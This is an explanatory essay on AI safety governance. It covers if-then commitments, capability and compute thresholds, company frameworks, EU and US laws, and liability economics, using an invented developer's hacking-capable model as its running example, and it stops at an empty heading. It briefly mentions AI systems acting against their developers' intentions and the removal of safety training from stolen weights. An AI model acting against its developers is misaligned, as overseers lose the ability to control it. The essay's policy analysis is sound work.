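# What should trigger decisions about AI development: factors developers control or harm in the world

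## How a rule connects evaluations to development decisions

Since 2023, companies that build large AI models, and some of the governments that oversee them, have written rules about when the work has to slow down. Under most of these rules, if someone observes a specified thing about a model, its training or release must wait or go ahead under tighter conditions. By June 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had each published a set of rules for their own models, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all six belonged. The rules deal with severe harms, such as biological and chemical weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that act against their developers' intentions.

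The "if" half of a rule is difficult to write. It could depend on how much computing was used to develop a model, how the model performs in tests, an estimate of the damage it may cause, or the damage it has already caused. Developers set some of these quantities but can only observe others.

### The parts of a rule

Suppose a developer called Brackley (the company and all its numbers are invented) sells access to a general-purpose language model, B3. The model can find common flaws in software and, with a skilled person guiding it, turn some of them into working attacks. Its successor, B4, is halfway through training and gets better at this every few weeks. Brackley's engineers were only trying to make a better programmer, but learning to repair code also teaches a model a good deal about breaking it.

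Brackley's rule, written in advance, requires staff to have B4 attack ten simulated company networks each time the computing used on it doubles, and again before any release. If B4 breaks into five of the ten with no human help, Brackley will hold the release until outside testers have tried and failed to get the public product to carry out such attacks. It will also tighten security around the model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run the model. The chief executive decides, on a safety team's advice.

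A trigger is what prompts the next step. Here it is a doubling of computing, an approaching release, or the number of broken networks. The threshold is the level at which the trigger takes effect, here five networks in ten. The evaluation is the test. The decision is what the developer then does, which may be to pause, restrict access, add safeguards or carry on. Many rules also have a safety buffer, meaning that the developer acts at a lower level than the one it fears. Brackley might act at three networks, since B4 could improve between tests.

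Who applies the rule matters a lot. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final call. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway. In both companies, people responsible for the business also judge the test results. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) notes that a company may underestimate its risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. A regulator can take over part of the job. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European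 Commission can demand information and access to models, and order recalls, from August 2, 2026.

### Where these rules came from

Anthropic and OpenAI published the first company frameworks in late 2023. That October, just before hosting a summit on AI safety, the UK government published a non-binding list of practices that developers and researchers were using or discussing. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) suggests that developers define each threshold by the outcome that would count as a breach, and link that outcome to dangerous capabilities the model might show. One example is a system whose release significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud.

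Nobody can measure an outcome like that directly, so the officials also wanted specific, testable observations that would let several observers with the same information agree on whether a model had met the threshold. They conceded that the science of evaluation was too young for any fixed set of tests to catch every risk reliably. In Brackley's case, the outcome is more successful attacks on companies, the capability is breaking into a defended network unaided, and the observation is breaking into five networks out of ten. The observation is the easiest of the three to check, but it is also the least directly connected to the harm people want to prevent.

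In May 2024, sixteen companies signed up to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and to monitor how close their models came to them. In the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if nothing could keep the risk below the threshold. Thresholds can be based on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards in place, the context of deployment, or other relevant risk factors. The commitments do not list training compute or harm that has already happened, though the last category could cover both. The signatories also agreed that it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

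Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described its general form in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. He called such rules "if-then commitments," a term he credits to an earlier paper. If a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. In the primer's worked example, the "tripwire" is a model that could coach a malicious person who has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The coaching would have to give that person a substantial chance, say more than one in ten, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer could deploy such a model only if determined users would reliably fail to get this help from it, and could store its weights only if terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them.

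The promise appeals partly because people who disagree about the future can all sign it. Someone who expects the capability next year can expect protections soon, while a sceptic expects to pay for little beyond the tests. However, Karnofsky did not think this kind of promise suited every risk. Where damage builds up from many small incidents, responding to problems as they appear may work better than making promises in advance.

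Anthropic has narrowed its original promise. Its first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from the measures it thinks the whole industry should take. It declines to commit to the industry-wide measures alone, arguing that if only one developer pauses, those with the weakest protections set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one.

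### Two jobs for a trigger

Under Brackley's rule, the doubling of compute starts a test and has no other effect on B4. The test result, five broken networks, delays the release. A rule can use both compute and capability as triggers, but people often confuse their two roles and ask which makes the better trigger.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, separates what triggers an evaluation from what determines whether a developer may proceed. Signatories run light, often automated evaluations at trigger points that they choose and justify beforehand, such as dates, amounts of training compute, stages of development, or changes in who can use the model and what it can access. Depending on the results and any reports of serious incidents, they test more deeply or carry out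 a full risk assessment, which is required in any case before they put the model on the market. Whether they may proceed depends on risk tiers, which they must define by capabilities and may also define by estimates of risk or the model's propensities (how it tends to behave). Signatories therefore don't have to stop merely because a training run passed a certain amount of compute.

A capability result can lead first to further evaluation and then to a decision about development. The Frontier Model Forum describes company frameworks in which a model that crosses an "enabling capability" threshold gets a closer risk assessment and stronger safeguards. The developer then evaluates the safeguards and decides whether the risk that remains with them in place is low enough to continue. At OpenAI, a model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical"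 capability also needs them during development.

Triggers for evaluations and triggers for decisions need different qualities because their mistakes have different consequences. If compute doubles and B4 is no better at hacking, Brackley has wasted a few days of testing. If Brackley holds B4 back for half a year because of a crude proxy, it loses customers, and defenders go without a tool for finding flaws. A trigger for evaluations should therefore be early and easy to measure, even if it is often wrong. A trigger for decisions has to measure something much closer to the harm. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, treats compute as at best an initial filter for models that may deserve scrutiny. The AI Act uses compute in much this way, and presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The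 code's drafters expect that threshold to cover hundreds of models within a few years, according to a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

Missed alarms are the more serious failure. Suppose B4 improves sharply during a late stage of training that uses little compute. Its training compute doesn't double, so nobody runs the test until shortly before release. By then B4 may have been able to break into five networks for months while its weights were still under the old, weaker security. The rule still delays the release, but the tighter security comes too late if a thief has already copied the weights.

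### From compute to harm

A rule can attach to any link in the chain that runs from a developer's choices to damage in the world.

1. Compute, data and algorithms. Brackley sets these directly and knows them before training starts, at least as plans.
2. Pretraining loss. In the first stage of training the model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Brackley cannot choose the number outright, but it can forecast the loss from smaller models and read it off throughout the run.
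3. Capabilities, or what the model can do. Brackley influences them through everything above, through later training, and through the tools it attaches. It can estimate them from earlier models, test for them during training, and test properly afterwards. Some it will learn about only when customers find them.
4. Safeguards and access. These include training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, vetting customers and guarding the weights. Brackley decides on all of them and can have testers attack them before release. How they stand up to real attackers it finds out later.
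5. What users, attackers and defenders do. Brackley can ban an account or warn a software maker about a flaw. It cannot make a hospital install the repair. Before release it has forecasts, and afterwards it sees only the part of the activity that passes through its own systems.
6. Harm. Brackley learns of this last, perhaps months later, and perhaps without being able to tell whether its model made any difference.

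Further down the list, the developer usually has less control and gets information later, but what it measures is closer to the harm the rule is meant to prevent. Safeguards are an exception, because they come after capabilities but Brackley controls them more directly until it publishes the weights or someone steals them. After that, anyone who has the weights can undo the refusal training. The earlier items on the list also predict the later ones imperfectly. Cohere, a developer with an interest in where regulators set thresholds, correctly argues in *The Limits of Thresholds* that a model's capabilities depend on data quality, model design and later optimisation as well as training compute.

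A developer directly controls compute but not capabilities. Capabilities are the link that people most often misclassify, because a developer can measure both before release. Brackley's engineers choose the data, computing and training tasks, but they can't set a result such as "three networks out of ten" and have to test the model to learn it. Their ways of influencing capabilities are also imprecise. As Karnofsky noted for the Carnegie Endowment, removing data on chemical and biological weapons may damage the model's general grasp of chemistry and biology, and the developer has to do it before an expensive training run begins.

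OpenAI faced a real case of this in August 2026, described in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Over a few days of internal tests, an upcoming model, Astra, did so well at programming and cybersecurity that the company concluded it could not rule out the Critical level. One way to reach that level is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. OpenAI paused the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all agentic uses of the model for risky actions. The company had not chosen Astra's level of ability and still did not know it after testing, but it acted because it could not rule out the Critical level.

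A low test score may mean that a model lacks a skill, or only that the testers prompted it badly or gave it the wrong tools. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective assessment than it would like.

### Harm that has happened and harm that someone expects

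Three different kinds of event at Brackley could be called harm. The first is realised harm, as when criminals use B3 to break into a hospital's network and the hospital cancels operations for a week. The second is estimated harm, which may never happen, as when Brackley's analysts estimate a 2% chance that releasing B4 will lead within a year to an attack costing over a billion dollars. The third is a test result, as when B4 breaks into five simulated networks. Nobody is hurt, but Brackley tests for this ability only because someone worked out a scenario in which it leads to damage.

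The field's terms make it easy to confuse estimated harm with harm that has already occurred. The "outcome" in the UK guidance's example is an increase in risk, which is an estimate about the future. A "risk threshold" also limits estimated harm. Under the "outcome-based" thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum describes, a developer names an intolerable result and a scenario leading to it, then tests whether its model could uniquely enable that scenario. A company could follow such a rule without examining any real incidents.

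Some of the rules also cover real incidents and near misses, such as when an administrator spots an intruder in a hospital's network and shuts the system down in time. The UK government wanted developers to report near misses to the authorities along with actual harm. Under the European Commission's code, signatories have reason to reassess their whole framework before the yearly review if a serious incident or near miss casts doubt on whether a model's risks are acceptable. A pause or recall would depend on what that reassessment found about the model and the rules around it.

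## The arguments for and against judging developers by what they control

After criminals use B3 to break into a hospital, a regulator could make Brackley pay for the damage. It could also look at factors from before the model's release, such as how much computing power Brackley used, what its tests found, and how it vetted customers. These are developer-controllable factors, which a developer either sets directly or can influence and measure before release. The argument for building rules around them has four premises.

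1. Developers can act on them. If a rule demands better security for a model's weights, Brackley's staff know what to do on Monday morning.
2. Developers know them before any harm happens.
3. They belong to one company, whereas harm usually has several causes, some of them beyond the company's reach.
4. Some harms are too large to pay for or impossible to undo, so a rule that waits for them comes too late.

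If all of this is right, decisions about training and release should depend on factors developers control, and harm that has already happened should serve mainly as a source of lessons. Economists have argued over nearly the same question since the 1970s, usually about factories, restaurants or doctors. Their work strongly supports the argument when a harm could bankrupt whoever caused it, but the argument is much weaker for ordinary damage.

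### Acting before the harm

A factor is easy to regulate if developers control it and know it early, but it also has to predict harm, and the four premises don't include the claim that it does. For example, Brackley sets the number of guards in its car park in advance, just as it sets B4's computing budget, but the number of guards doesn't predict whether B4 will cause harm.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider capabilities a better proxy for risk than training compute. They consider risk estimates the most direct measure, but still highly unreliable. They advise companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, use that limit to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. Judging developers by what they control therefore still requires studying harm, because capability thresholds depend on evidence that a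 given capability leads to a given kind of damage, and some of that evidence can only come from real incidents.

It also matters who knows most about the danger. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compared safety rules with liability, the legal duty to pay for harm after it happens. Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, thought the choice between them depended on four things: whether the authorities or private parties know more about the risk, whether those who cause harm could pay for it in full, whether victims would actually sue, and what each system costs to run.

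Liability has an advantage where private parties know more than regulators, because it leaves the choice of precautions to those parties. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives the example of someone who cuts down a tree that hits the neighbour's garage. No regulator knows much about that tree, but an owner who expects to pay for the garage will think about where it might fall.

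Brackley likewise knows far more about B4 than any ministry does. But a developer may not understand the worst risks, as happened to OpenAI with Astra. Governments may also know things that companies don't, such as which foreign groups are trying to steal model weights. Shavell extended the model to cover a regulator with private knowledge of this kind. If companies underestimate the danger, liability leads them to take even less care than before, so a rule set beforehand looks better.

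### Tracing harm to a developer

The economist Donald Wittman observed in 1977 that lawsuits can be the less attractive option when monitoring injuries and assigning responsibility for them costs more than monitoring precautions, according to the *Introduction* to a book on regulation and litigation (Kessler, 2010).

The hospital attack could easily be such a case. The criminals may have used B3 to find a flaw, a rival's model to write the attack, and an ordinary email to get inside. The hospital may have ignored a software update for five months. A court would have to decide whether the attack would have failed without B3, but the only people who know are abroad and not responding. By contrast, an inspector can check whether Brackley ran its test on ten simulated networks by asking for the records.

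Courts do badly at matching compensation to negligence, even when the records are good. Kessler describes a study of 30,000 patients in New York hospitals in 1984. Only one in fifteen patients injured by negligence received compensation, and five-sixths of the compensated cases showed no evidence of negligence. Medicine ought to be one of the easier settings, since patients at least know which hospital treated them.

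Wittman's comparison doesn't always favour monitoring precautions, though. Anyone can count cancelled operations, but it takes an expert to tell whether Brackley's testers really tried to make B4 misbehave. If Brackley runs the model on its own computers, it also has logs of what each customer asked, which investigators can use to trace an attack to an account. They can no longer do this once Brackley publishes the weights.

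More than one party can be responsible for a controllable factor, too. Brackley alone decides the size of its training run, but a customer that connects B3 to its own hacking tools, or trains the model further, helps produce the resulting capabilities. The claim that one company is responsible for these factors is therefore strongest for compute and weight security, and weaker for capabilities.

### When the harm is more than the company can pay

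Liability can change what companies do before a disaster happens, since a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. But this incentive is limited because no company can expect to pay more than it has.

Suppose Brackley has $200 billion in assets, and releasing B4 carries a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm, the probability multiplied by the damage, is $1 billion. If the catastrophe happens, victims can recover at most $200 billion from Brackley, so its expected liability is only $200 million. Now suppose a $300 million safeguard would halve the risk.

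| | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to everyone | Brackley's expected liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the safeguard | 0.1% | $1 billion | $200 million |
| With the safeguard | 0.05% | $500 million | $100 million |
| Saving | | $500 million | $100 million |

The safeguard costs $300 million and would bring society $500 million in benefits, so it is worth buying from society's point of view. But if Brackley cares only about money, it will not buy the safeguard, because doing so would save Brackley only $100 million.

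Shavell's model shows how far the company's spending on care falls short of what is best for society. Let x be what it spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, h the harm, y the company's assets, and q the chance that victims sue successfully. Society wants to minimize x + p(x)h, but the company wants to minimize x + p(x)q·min{h, y}, where min{h, y} is the smaller of the harm and the assets. The company stops spending when another dollar of care would reduce its expected liability by only one dollar. Brackley has assets worth a fifth of the harm and is certain to be sued successfully, so that dollar would prevent $5 of expected harm. If victims had only a 50% chance of tracing the catastrophe to B4, it would prevent $10.

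Once the harm exceeds the company's assets, any further increase gives it no extra reason for care. Brackley would be bankrupt whether a catastrophe cost $1 trillion or $10 trillion. Real companies have other motives, since they worry about their reputations and their staff would have to live through the catastrophe like everyone else. But competitors who are about to release their own models put pressure on them to take less care.

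Setting a rule beforehand largely avoids the problem. If inspectors are certain to check, the penalty for skipping the safeguard only has to exceed the $300 million the safeguard costs, and Brackley can easily pay that much. Even if they check one time in ten, a penalty of just over $3 billion is enough.

The weakness of such a rule is that the regulator may not know how dangerous each company is. In Shavell's model, the regulator has to set one standard for everyone. In a numerical example where the possible harm is spread evenly between $10,000 and $100,000, the best standard requires everyone to spend $86.12 on care. That is the right amount for someone whose accident would cause $55,000 in harm, too much for anyone safer, and too little for anyone more dangerous. Liability alone does better than this standard if the parties have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, or $70,000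 and a 65% chance, but worse if they have $60,000 and a 50% chance.

In the two cases where liability works better than the rule, using both is better still. The required spending can then fall to $70 and $76, because the threat of a lawsuit leads the more dangerous parties to spend more than the minimum. In the third case, adding liability to the rule brings no improvement.

If Brackley's trillion-dollar risk came true, the company could pay for a smaller share of the harm than the parties in Shavell's third case, who could pay for 60% of the worst harm. But it could pay 4,000 times over for a cyberattack that costs a hospital $50 million. The argument from inability to pay therefore applies to catastrophes but not to ordinary damage. Shavell similarly argued that liability can handle typical accidents, but that governments should directly constrain serious health or environmental hazards.

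The case for acting early is stronger when harm can't be undone. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani describe a similar dispute over medicines during the COVID-19 crisis, when some people wanted rigorous trials before approval and others wanted faster approval followed by regulation based on real-world evidence. Unlike a drug, which a regulator can withdraw from pharmacies, a model's weights cannot be withdrawn after strangers have copied them.

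### Making companies pay for near misses

One way to strengthen liability is to increase the money available to pay claims. Galle's *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation* argues that scholars who favour rules applied after the fact have overlooked their social cost, especially when the firms causing harm have limited liability. A response, *In Praise of Some Ex Post Regulation* (2016), includes a role for mandatory liability insurance. If Brackley had to hold a $100 billion policy on top of its own assets, the expected payout would rise from $200 million to $300 million. The insurer would presumably want to inspect Brackley's tests and security before setting the premium, so a private inspector would be judging Brackley by factors it controls. But $300 million is still less than a third of the expected harm, and few insurers would want to sell the policy.

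Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a more ambitious fix in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award punitive damages, on top of compensation, when an AI system causes limited harm in a way that could have become an uninsurable catastrophe. The damages would reflect the catastrophic risk the developer took. Weil would drop the usual US requirement of malice or recklessness for punitive damages in these cases.

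Brackley's expected liability is $800 million below the expected harm. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the flaw behind the catastrophic risk first shows up in a $50 million accident. Punitive damages of $80 billion after such an accident would close the gap by adding 1% of $80 billion, or $800 million, to Brackley's expected costs, and Brackley can pay those damages. The incentive also works years before any catastrophe, so the complaint that liability comes too late is much weaker.

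The scheme depends on small accidents being fairly common as warnings of a catastrophe. If the small accident were no likelier than the catastrophe, at 0.1%, the damages would have to be $800 billion, but Brackley has only $200 billion in assets. For Brackley to be able to pay, the accident has to be at least four times as likely as the catastrophe. The scheme wouldn't cover a danger that arrives without smaller accidents first. It also wouldn't cover a near miss that hurt nobody, because only someone with an injury can sue.

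A harder problem is estimating the 0.1% and the $1 trillion. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, points out that a tax on risky activity requires the state to work out the expected harm, while liability only requires injurers to pay for the harm that occurs. Weil's damages give up that advantage because, although a real accident triggers them, their size depends on an estimate of a harm that never happened, with opposing experts on each side. A company facing an $80 billion bill for a small accident would also have a strong incentive not to report it.

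Even so, the proposal shows that the fourth premise supports a narrower conclusion than it first appears to. Some harms are too large to pay for, which is a good reason not to wait for them, but this does not rule out acting on smaller harms that have the same cause.

### What accidents reveal about effort

The premises also assume that it is unfair or unhelpful to judge developers by things they only partly control. Economists who study employment contracts have good reasons to doubt this. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, considered an employer who cannot see how hard a worker tries, only a result that depends on both effort and luck. In one of the paper's examples, a repairer's effort affects how long a machine is likely to run before it breaks.

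In the best contract, pay departs from simple risk sharing according to the ratio f_a/f, where f is the probability of the observed result at the agreed level of effort and f_a is the rate at which that probability rises with effort. The worker gets a bonus if the ratio is positive, which means the result is more typical of hard work, and a penalty if it is negative. Any further information about effort, however imperfect, can make both sides better off. A measure is useless only if it adds nothing to what the other measures already show about effort, regardless of whether the worker fully controls it.

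This objection is serious because a careful developer will presumably see fewer successful attacks than a careless one. Although Brackley cannot control what criminals do with B3, each attack is therefore some evidence of how careful Brackley is. Accidents may even be better evidence than internal tests in one respect, since the developer designs the tests.

A developer's record of common accidents is better evidence of how careful it is than its record of rare ones. Suppose that a careful developer has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careless one 0.2%. A year without a catastrophe is only 1.001 times as likely for the careful developer, which is almost no evidence. Suppose also that minor incidents occur independently, about five a year for the careful developer and ten for the careless one. After three years, an observer could tell the two apart with about a 5% chance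 of error. Holmström's principle is therefore a better argument for watching small incidents and near misses than for waiting for a disaster.

The principle also matters less where someone can see the developer's actions directly. Holmström notes that with complete monitoring, an employer can penalise bad behaviour and needs no other evidence of effort. A regulator with the right records can establish how much computing a training run used, but it can't as easily establish how hard Brackley's testers tried, so the record of incidents is useful for judging their effort.

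On the other side, Harris and Raviv (1979) found that an employer gains nothing by monitoring the actions of a worker who is risk neutral, meaning indifferent between a gamble and its average value. Such a worker can bear the consequences instead. Applied to AI, this would favour judging companies by outcomes alone, but it assumes that they can bear the consequences, and Brackley can cover only a fifth of the damage from its catastrophe. *Moral Hazard Severity and Contract Design* (Dye and Sridharan, 2005) also qualifies Holmström's result. It shows that when a worker must both create a project and report honestly that it exists, whether a measure belongs in the contract depends on the severity of the conflict between employer and worker as well as on how informative the measure is.

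All these papers concern how to reward or punish someone for work. A release decision has an extra constraint because it can only use evidence that already exists. Brackley therefore cannot use harm from B4 to decide whether to release B4, though it can use harm from B3. If B3's safeguards repeatedly failed in ways that the tests had missed, Brackley's regulator should trust the same tests less when it assesses B4.

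### Dangers outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to a different part of the argument in *AI safety is not a model property*. They say that, with a few exceptions, nobody can tell whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. For example, a phishing email is mostly an ordinary email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to open an attachment. The malicious part is in the attachment, which the model never sees, so a developer would have to stop the model from writing any emails to stop it from writing phishing emails.

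Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most of what a would-be terrorist would ask concerns general laboratory work, so a model that reliably gave no help with biological weapons would have to refuse bioengineering questions altogether. They would put most defences against misuse where the attacks arrive, such as email scanners and lists of malicious websites in the case of phishing.

If they are right, B4's score of five networks in ten doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of harm. The same model would do much less damage in a country where hospitals install their updates than in one where they don't. A threshold that is sensible this year could be too strict after defences improve, or too lax if attackers find a better way to use the model.

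Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They accept that developers should train models to refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They also want testers to look for new offensive abilities, such as automating a whole cyberattack. That is a capability evaluation, but its main purpose is to give defenders early warning so they can prepare, not to delay a release.

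Developers also control factors that aren't properties of a model. Brackley decides who gets an account, what it monitors, and how quickly it reports misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want companies that host models to meet standards for monitoring and reporting. Their essay is a strong objection to testing a model and then certifying it as safe, but a much weaker one to judging the company by everything it does.

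Context also matters less as models get stronger. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor cited research that found little additional cybersecurity risk from using open models to search automatically for software flaws. By 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra could break into well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws. A hospital that installs every update could still be vulnerable, because no update exists for a flaw that only the attacker has found.

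One of their warnings applies directly to capability thresholds. A developer that searches hard for dangerous uses may find one it can't prevent, and then have to admit that it is releasing the model anyway, so not looking is more comfortable. They therefore want outsiders with better incentives to lead the testing, which seems right for any rule under which a bad result costs the developer money.

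### Rules that stop harmless work

A rule based on something other than harm will sometimes stop people who would have caused no harm. Shavell's single standard made every safer-than-average party spend too much, and a fixed limit on AI models can do the same. Karnofsky answers, in the primer for the Carnegie Endowment, that an if-then commitment doesn't restrict models without the dangerous capability. This helps with a chatbot that has no knowledge of biology, but it helps less with B4, whose ability to find flaws also makes it useful to the people repairing them.

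Liability for harm can also discourage useful work. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that when innovation benefits the public more than the innovator, setting safety standards beforehand can make society better off by reducing the risk of litigation. In some situations, they would exempt companies that met the standards from all liability. Some evidence from medicine is consistent with their argument. Kessler reports that caps on damages and similar reforms reduced spending on elderly heart patients without affecting their health, which suggests that fear of lawsuits had led doctors to order treatment of little value. Another study that Kessler summarises found that a 1988 programme that sharply cut vaccine makers' liability lowered prices without affecting safety. Vaccine makers already had to satisfy a regulator before selling anything.

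One clear disadvantage of rules based on controllable factors is that someone has to check every company, including those that never hurt anybody. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) illustrates this with restaurant sprinklers. A sprinkler system costs $2,000 and cuts the chance of a $100,000 fire from 4% to 1%, so it saves $3,000 in expected harm. If checking for sprinklers costs $500, a regulator that inspects every restaurant spends $500 per restaurant. A court that checks only after a fire spends an average of $5 per restaurant, because restaurants that expect to pay for fires install sprinklers, and then only 1% of them burn. Random inspections narrow the gap but don't close it, because inspectors would have to visit at least 2% of restaurants, at an average cost of $10 per restaurant.

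The advantage of waiting for harm is large when there are thousands of restaurants and much smaller when there are a handful of leading AI developers. Brackley's $300 million safeguard reduces expected harm by $500 million, so checking that it exists is worthwhile if the check costs less than $200 million. Shavell also warns that the advantage of waiting may disappear when firms cannot pay or victims cannot prove what caused their injuries. Both problems are likely in an AI catastrophe.

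The sprinkler example also shows that one rule can use realised harm and controllable factors for different purposes. Under negligence law, a fire triggers the inquiry, but the court then asks whether the owner took proper care. An owner who had installed the sprinklers pays nothing, however bad the fire. After the hospital attack, a court could likewise examine Brackley's tests, security and monitoring. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that training compute could also help indicate whether the developer should have foreseen the harm.

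## Training compute as the trigger

Of the factors a developer controls, training compute is the easiest to write into law. It is a single number that the developer can estimate before training begins, and an inspector can check it without knowing anything about hacking or biology. The European Union, California and New York all use it to decide which models their rules cover. But in December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year fell below the threshold California and New York chose.

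### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train a model. Engineers usually count floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are sums and products of numbers with a decimal point. For a language model, they can estimate the total before the run with a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it is trained on. Predicting one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, engineers count only the ones used.

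Suppose B4 has 200 billion active parameters and Brackley plans to train it on 20 trillion tokens. The estimate is 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

Brackley can check this against its hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. If Brackley's chips average 40% of full speed, 20,000 of them would finish B4 in about 16 weeks. A cloud company that rents out the chips could make the same calculation without seeing the model.

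People disagree about which operations to count as training compute. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, because studies linking compute to performance measured that stage and fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. Other companies may also fine-tune the same model many times, and each time would require a new count. The EU AI Act's recitals include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. California's law includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. The broader count is now better, because developers rely on reinforcement learning far more than they did in 2024.

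### What the laws require

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the hardware it runs on. The duty to notify begins once the developer knows that a model will pass the threshold, so Brackley would have to report B4 while still training it. Brackley could argue that B4 poses no systemic risk despite its compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds.

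California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report with each new model of that size and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, lawmakers wanted the law to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims.

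New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz treats the New York and California laws as a single framework of published safety plans, model reports, internal-use risk reports and incident reports.

The gap between the European and American thresholds is larger than it looks. B4 is well over the European threshold, but Brackley could double both the model's parameters and its training tokens and use 9.6 × 10^25 operations, which is still under the American threshold.

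None of these laws stops a training run merely because it is large. The first compute threshold, which President Biden set by executive order in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked, did not do so either. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained on biological sequence data. In practice, developers who cross a compute threshold have had to do more testing and paperwork, and in Europe they must also reduce any risks they find in testing.

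### The case for a filter, and Hooker's case against it

Heim and Koessler defend this limited use. Compute predicts harm only loosely, through its links to prediction error and capabilities. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes the link to error as fairly smooth and the link to capabilities as uneven. For example, early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a simple arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when performance jumped.

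Because compute is only loosely linked to risk, Heim and Koessler would use it to choose which models to examine, and use measures such as capability tests to decide which safeguards those models need. They would let a regulator require some precautions based on compute alone, provided the developer could drop them if they later proved unnecessary. Their main reasons are that a developer knows its compute before there is a model to test, and that compute is expensive, so a high threshold exempts small firms.

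Sara Hooker, who led the research lab at the AI developer Cohere, published the best-known critique of compute thresholds in 2024. Her main evidence, which Cohere summarised for policymakers, is that small models often outperform much larger ones. For example, the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters.

That comparison overstates the problem, because a threshold counts operations, and training a small model on enough text can take a lot of them. Meta trained the small Llama-3 on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the rule above, Llama-3 took about 7 × 10^23 operations and Falcon about 4 × 10^24. Llama-3, the better model, still used only about a fifth of the compute, so Hooker's point still holds, though less strongly.

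Cohere's summary also points out that two equally capable models can carry different risks, depending on their training data, their safety training and where people use them. It adds that no model was likely to meet the thresholds governments had chosen by mid-2024, so regulators watching for very large models might neglect harm from existing ones.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks what the thresholds are for. If regulators use compute only to decide which developers to question, they don't need it to measure risk precisely. But a dangerous model below the threshold never reaches the capability tests that were supposed to correct for how crudely compute measures risk.

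### Strong models below the line

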